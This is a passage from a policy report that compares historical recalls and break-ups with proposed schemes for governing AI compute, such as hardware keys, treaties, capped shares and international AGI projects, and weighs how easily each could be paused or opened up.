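The occupation also had an army in the country and a defeated government that had to follow its instructions. A modern state might have comparable power over a company, but no outside authority has it over the United States or China. We can therefore learn very little from the break-up of the zaibatsu about how anyone could open up access to compute that a powerful state controls.

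### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages as international control took hold. The Soviet Union wanted countries to abolish the weapons before setting up the authority, and refused to give up its veto over punishments for breaking the rules. It also argued that no negotiation could be fair while one side could use its monopoly to coerce the other.

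The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had stopped work on atomic bombs in the meantime. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, who took part in the negotiations, as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the programme, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

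The holder had offered to open up its monopoly, but on terms that let it keep its advantage until everyone else had submitted to inspection. A country or company that offered to share its compute only after its rivals had accepted controls could expect a similar refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the plan for lessons about AI and note that many proposals from that period started from the fact that atomic energy could produce electricity as well as bombs. Chips also have both beneficial and dangerous uses, so countries that want the benefits have a reason to refuse limits whatever they think of the dangers.

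The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended without anybody agreeing to share it. In September 1949, an American air force unit detected radioactive material over the Pacific, which showed that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb. Experts had expected this around 1952, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago*. Spies had helped, but Soviet industry still had to produce the uranium and plutonium.

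A holder of concentrated compute could lose its lead in the same way, and perhaps sooner than it expected. Trained models are far easier to copy than a bomb, since a thief needs only the weights and some chips to run them on. Advanced chips are probably harder to copy than the bomb was, because so few companies can make them. The end of the American monopoly also did little for countries that had no bombs. They now faced two nuclear powers instead of one, and an arms race between the two. Someone who wants compute opened up to give citizens or small countries a say would likewise gain little if a rival state built its own.

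### When gathering back works and opening up lasts

The table compares the seven cases on the same measures. Where a figure is a range or "unknown", the records don't support anything more exact.

| Case | Holders | What moved | Time | Consent or compulsion | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads | 3 states besides Russia for strategic weapons | All known warheads | 5 years | Consent, for aid and assurances | None known |
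| Reactor fuel | More than 100 sites | About 7 tonnes | More than 25 years, still under way | Consent, with replacement fuel | Some reactors, and all military stocks |
| Australian guns | Very many private owners | 640,000 guns; share of banned guns unknown | 1 year | Ban with payment | Unknown, still surfacing after 20 years |
| Chinese Bitcoin mining | Unknown | Perhaps half of the country's capacity | Months | Compulsion | 12% of world mining in 2026 |
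| AT&T | 1 company, split into 8 | About 70% of its book value | 10 years from the lawsuit | Settlement of a lawsuit | 7 of the 8 parts in two companies by 2006 |
| Zaibatsu | A few families | Control of the main industrial groups | Within a 7-year occupation | Compulsion by an occupying army | Looser business groups |
| American atomic monopoly | 1 state | Nothing shared | Ended after 4 years | Neither; a rival built its own | Two rival arsenals |

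These cases can't provide a value for g or o. They were chosen because they are famous, and cases often become famous by ending in striking success or failure. Governments also usually begin recalls only when they expect them to work, and proposals that officials quietly dropped leave few records. Even a random sample of this size would prove little, because if recalls succeeded only half the time, one sample in sixteen would still show four successes out of four.

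The recalls show a conflict between speed and completeness. Those that relied on consent recovered nearly everything they aimed for but took from five years to several decades, while compulsory recalls took a year or less and left an unknown amount uncollected. A pause that had to begin within months would need to be as fast as the Australian scheme and as complete as the warhead transfers, and none of these recalls was both.

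Good records seem to have helped more than anything else. Officials recovering warheads and reactor fuel knew roughly what they were looking for and where it was, while those recovering guns had no reliable count to start from. Large data centres are therefore likely to be recoverable, as reactor fuel was, given enough time and something to offer in return. Chips in small private clusters would be harder to recover, like the guns and the mining machines. Distributing chips widely would put more of them in such clusters, which supports the first half of the asymmetry claim. The importance of records also suggests that a government could avoid much of this difficulty by registering chips before they spread.

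The second half of the claim gets less support. A stronger authority twice broke up concentrated companies, but one break-up came ten years after the government sued and the other required a military occupation. None of these holders had AI systems that could do the work of its staff or soldiers, so we can't infer from these cases whether an owner with such systems could be broken up at all. The cases are better evidence of what happens after a break-up. In both the United States and Japan, the parts regrouped once governments relaxed the rules that had kept them separate. A government that divided up a hyperscaler would have to keep blocking mergers and large cross-holdings for as long as it wanted the compute to stay in different hands.

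## Arrangements meant to keep both choices open

Several proposals try to protect a government against both losing chips and being unable to dislodge those who hold them. They would give custody, ownership and access to different parties, or let another party switch the chips off. If everyone kept to the rules, most would raise the recovery chance or the opening chance, and some would raise both. How well they would work in a crisis depends on who could break the rules and whether anyone else could respond in time.

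### Many owners in monitored buildings

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners of small clusters would move their chips into monitored data centres but still own them. Hyperscalers would keep their own data centres, so the scheme wouldn't by itself spread ownership. But a government could encourage thousands of universities and companies to buy chips without making the chips harder to recover. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could require it to merge some of them.

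Gathering chips into known buildings also makes them easier to seize. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised data centres and the monitoring of training, but argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligent AI. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral controls as safeguards. Foreign inspectors would probably at least notice a seizure quickly.

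The states that lead the treaty would be harder to restrain. Only the executive council, at first just the United States and China, could amend the treaty, while other members could only make recommendations. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to send its larger clusters and chip-making machines to places the council approved, or permanently disable them. This rule would protect the ability to recover chips even if the treaty started to collapse, but a country that thought the two leaders were abusing their position could leave only by giving up its compute.

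Barnett proposes that small buyers rent from the cloud instead of buying chips. This needs no treaty, and a provider can close an account at once. He presents his recommendations as a cheap way to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI, not as a remedy for concentrated power. One objection is that cloud owners would keep their power. A law could guarantee access, and customers could divide their work among several providers, but neither measure would help much if the providers acted together.

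Owning chips in a monitored building keeps more options open than renting them. An owner who distrusted the building's operator could apply to move the chips to another monitored site, but a tenant would have to find another provider with spare capacity. Ownership costs more at the start, though. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, and a small laboratory may need them for only a month. A government could let such users rent and still encourage larger ones to own.

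### Chips that need permission to run

Hardware-enabled mechanisms might let custody spread as well. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's series on these mechanisms (2025) describes chips that enforce limits on training wherever they are. The chips would accept new rules only with digital signatures from all or most of the participating states. In theory, governments could then let the chips spread with hardly any tracking, because even a smuggled chip would be useless for forbidden training, though Aarne and Petrie expect that inspectors would still have to check for tampering.

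With such limits, whether the choice can be undone depends on the people who hold the keys rather than on the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. Scher and colleagues mention the opposite design as an optional addition to their treaty. Chips would need approval from several parties, so the others could shut down a country's chips if that country left the treaty.

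Many other designs fall between these. If there are n key holders and a chip needs signatures from k of them, it stops when n − k + 1 refuse. As an example with invented numbers, suppose five states hold keys and decide independently. Each has a 70% chance of refusing its signature when a pause is necessary, and a 10% chance of refusing when there is no good reason.

| Signatures a chip needs | Refusals that stop it | Chance it stops when a pause is necessary | Chance it stops without good reason |
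|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 17% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 84% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 99.8% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures is a good compromise only if the states decide independently. If three of the five belonged to one alliance, they could license their own chips and shut down everyone else's. The alliance would then control most of the world's compute without owning it.

The rules could also become impossible to change. If every state has to sign an update, any one of them can block it. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to break the limits on a very large number of chips, then refuses to sign later updates, leaving it the only state free of the rules. They think even the possibility of this could make the scheme unacceptable to important states. They expect an agreement to be more stable if chips only report what they are doing, because the other states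 could abandon their own limits as soon as they detected cheating.

Some design choices would limit the key holders' power. Two rival blocs could each make a security processor for every chip, and the chip would stop working if the two processors' outputs didn't match. Aarne and Petrie also suggest always allowing a baseline of computation, such as any work on a small enough cluster or running models that the authorities have confirmed to be safe. This would protect chip owners from key holders who abused their power. But if an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, the key holders couldn't stop people from running it.

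### Compute that grows during a pause

Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines shared keys with threats of physical force. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States and China would agree to pause software progress around 2030 but keep building compute, which could help make AI safer. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its data centres in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular "continue" messages from the other country. If one country broke the agreement, the other would withhold its messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

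Forethought objects that the growing stock of compute would make a breakdown more dangerous. Under the plan, world compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute would take about 15 days in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also have published new algorithms too dangerous for anyone to use, and a cheater could adopt them all at once.

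A simple version of Aarne and Petrie's model of cheating helps show why this matters. Give a value of 1 to keeping the present balance of power, w to winning a race, and 0 to losing or to a catastrophe. If the first country to cheat has a chance q of winning, provided that the race doesn't end in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is c, then cheating pays when

qw(1 − c) > 1.

With w at 1.5 and q at 0.75, a government gains by cheating only if c is below 11%. If a large stock of chips raised q to 0.95, it would gain as long as c was below 30%. But a faster intelligence explosion would probably also raise c, and a government that believed this would have more reason to keep the agreement. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends heavily on whether later leaders stay convinced of the danger.

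Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a cheated country would carry out its threat. If the United States cheated, China could race with its own data centres intact, or destroy the American ones and lose its own in return. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots that made up much of the economy. China might even come out of the exchange relatively weaker, because each country would keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in the proportions that existed before the agreement. Forethought estimates that China's compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

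A third major holder would complicate the threat further. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could disable all of Europe's compute alone. China and Europe could also cheat together. Spreading compute among more states could therefore weaken this kind of enforcement, even if everyone knew where all the chips were.

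Forethought is nevertheless sympathetic to Plan A. With more compute, developers could use large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of smaller ones that reason in a form nobody can follow. The AI Futures Project also knew about the problem, which is why mutual destruction is so central to its plan. If a catastrophe were almost certain anyway, speeding up the intelligence explosion couldn't make matters much worse.

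Forethought leans towards banning new compute first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add data centres later, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones they had already built. This option-value argument covers only one of the irreversible steps, building data centres. Nobody can unlearn a better training method, and Forethought accepts that new methods would probably leak to secret projects. Slow software progress could therefore leave governments unable to restore the previous level of safety, even if they had built no new chips.

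Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that limits AI research and lets its council cap yearly chip production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Such a cap would leave less compute for a cheater to exploit. Governments could still spread ownership by directing the replacement chips to new owners.

### Capped shares and a tracked supply

Another option is to allow several large holders but limit how much compute each may have. Aarne and Petrie discuss caps on states' data-centre compute as a way to stop any one state from getting too far ahead. They point out that tracking the chip supply would be enough, so this would need no special chips. A legislature could apply the same idea to companies. If it capped each at 10% of the total, at least ten companies would hold the chips, probably still in large data centres that a government could easily find.

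A government could cap a company's share of AI compute without confiscating any chips. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If it bought no more chips while the world's stock doubled every year, its share would fall to 10% in about 16 months. If factories only replaced the 20% of chips that went out of use each year, the same fall would take a little over four years.

Companies could evade a cap through subsidiaries, joint ventures or long leases. A cap on ownership wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from renting all of Colossus 1, so the rule would also have to count chips a company can access without owning them. Ten companies under the cap could also act together. And limiting each company's share doesn't limit the total amount of compute. At the end of 2025, 10% of the world's chips was more than OpenAI was using, so a company under the cap could still train a frontier model.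 The cap would protect against dominance by one company more than against dangerous training.

States might not accept such a cap. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, so it would lose most of its lead if every major power had the same limit. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such guarantees would require leading states to give up a very significant advantage, but argue that a leading state might prefer this to a conflict with rivals who feared falling behind permanently. A government could impose a cap within its own country without its rivals' consent.

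A government could also let many owners keep chips on their own premises but tightly control the supply. Under the draft treaty, authorities would track each new AI chip from factory to installation, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making such chips. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, but sales of chip-making machines would need the whole council's agreement. The treaty would still require larger clusters to be in monitored sites, but a government could adopt supply tracking without that requirement.

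This approach would avoid the biggest problem in Australia's gun recall, the lack of a reliable initial count. It would also put pressure on anyone who hid registered chips, because they couldn't buy replacements. But the hidden chips would wear out far too slowly to help a pause that had to begin within months.

The countries that controlled the supply would gain power over everyone who needed chips. They could refuse new sales but couldn't switch off chips already sold, so their customers would have some time to respond. No single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately keep it divided. It would be harder to prevent an alliance of the main suppliers. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature, and warns that tracking would become much harder if production spread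 to more places. Dispersed ownership would therefore leave the best chance of recovering from a mistake if chip production stayed concentrated.

### A single project with limited duties

Hadshar and Davidson have doubts about a single Western project, but in their note for Forethought they also suggest a less powerful version, restricted to pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Rules could also limit how the project made money and prevent it from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying.

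A single AI project would be relatively easy to pause if its leaders wanted to, or if somebody could overrule them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to stop a project run by the US government. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model.

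A board with legal powers partly answers the objection that a single project could abandon its own rules, since the project's managers couldn't repeal a law. But the board would depend on the project for information and on the government to enforce its decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government monopolise the compute needed for frontier training, though experts disagree about how far the act reaches. If the government did this, private companies could adapt the project's models but would have no chips to train replacements.

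How long the companies kept their access would depend on what the project shared. If it let them use its models through an online service, it could close the service at any time. If it gave them copies of the weights, they could keep running the models on any chips they could get. Hadshar and Davidson propose a similar rule under which a private developer that gets ahead of its rivals would have to sell them the weights of models trained with one tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

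If a developer's training compute and algorithmic efficiency both tripled every year, this rule would keep its rivals about a year behind. If automated research sped up progress, the leader would have to release models more often, because the rule is based on compute rather than time. Hadshar and Davidson think that this and other measures, if governments implemented them well, could make the risk of one developer gaining a decisive advantage very low.

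Sharing weights makes it harder for the leading project to shut others out, but nobody can reliably take the weights back, even during a later pause. Sharing also gives thieves more companies to target, and a model that seemed safe when the leader sold it might later prove dangerous.

### A project run by several states

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes dividing control of a single project among governments. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found it with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, four countries that are important to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project unless the project approved them. The proposal borrows much of its structure from Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation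 that ran communications satellites.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree, and any four could block it. The other members couldn't overrule the United States, because together they would have only 48% of the votes.

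The founders would also share physical control. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could use its part alone.

The United States would still be the member best able to break these rules. It would host half of the chips, and it might be able to disable the kill switches and seize a working copy of the model, since a model has to be decrypted to run. The note says the United States might not accept foreign kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The other founders could then reduce the project's compute but couldn't stop the United States from using the rest.

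Other countries would have more influence before the project began. They could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or to build a rival project. The founding terms would be temporary, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Temporary terms would leave room to correct mistakes, but the members might have to renegotiate when the United States needed them least.

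The note tentatively calls the idea feasible and desirable, but its author has become more hesitant, partly because a software-driven intelligence explosion may be less dramatic than expected. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving such a project a monopoly on only some of the training above a compute threshold. That would leave a larger number of capable developers outside the project, but a government would have more developers to stop if it imposed a pause.

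### How the arrangements compare

None of these works rates the arrangements against one another, so the ratings in the table are a judgment based on the arguments above. They assume that any hardware limits work as planned and that AI can't yet replace soldiers and officials. "Recovery" means the chance that somebody could bring the compute under control for a pause, and "opening" means the chance that people outside the leading group could gain lasting control of some of it.

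| Arrangement | Recovery | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Many owners in monitored sites | High: authorities already know where the chips are and can monitor them | Medium: owners keep title, but governments control the sites |
| Cloud access instead of direct sales | High: providers can close accounts and have the chips in known places | Low: customers own no chips and can lose access |
| Widely spread chips with shared keys | Medium: key holders can act remotely, but may disagree | Medium: many people have chips, but an alliance of key holders could control them |
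| Plan A | Low once compute has grown: a breakdown could outrun any response | Medium between the two powers, low for others: only the two can restrain each other |
| Several holders with capped shares | High: the holders are few and their sites are large | Medium: no company dominates, but several could collude or evade the cap |
| Single project limited to pre-training | Medium: one order can stop training, but not the use of shared weights | Low: other companies may have models but lack the chips to train new ones |
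| International project | High: any of several governments may be able to stop it | Medium: other founders can block the United States but not overrule it |
| Dispersed owners with a tracked supply | Medium: a register helps, but owners can still hide chips or refuse to give them up | High: many owners already have custody, although suppliers can refuse replacements |
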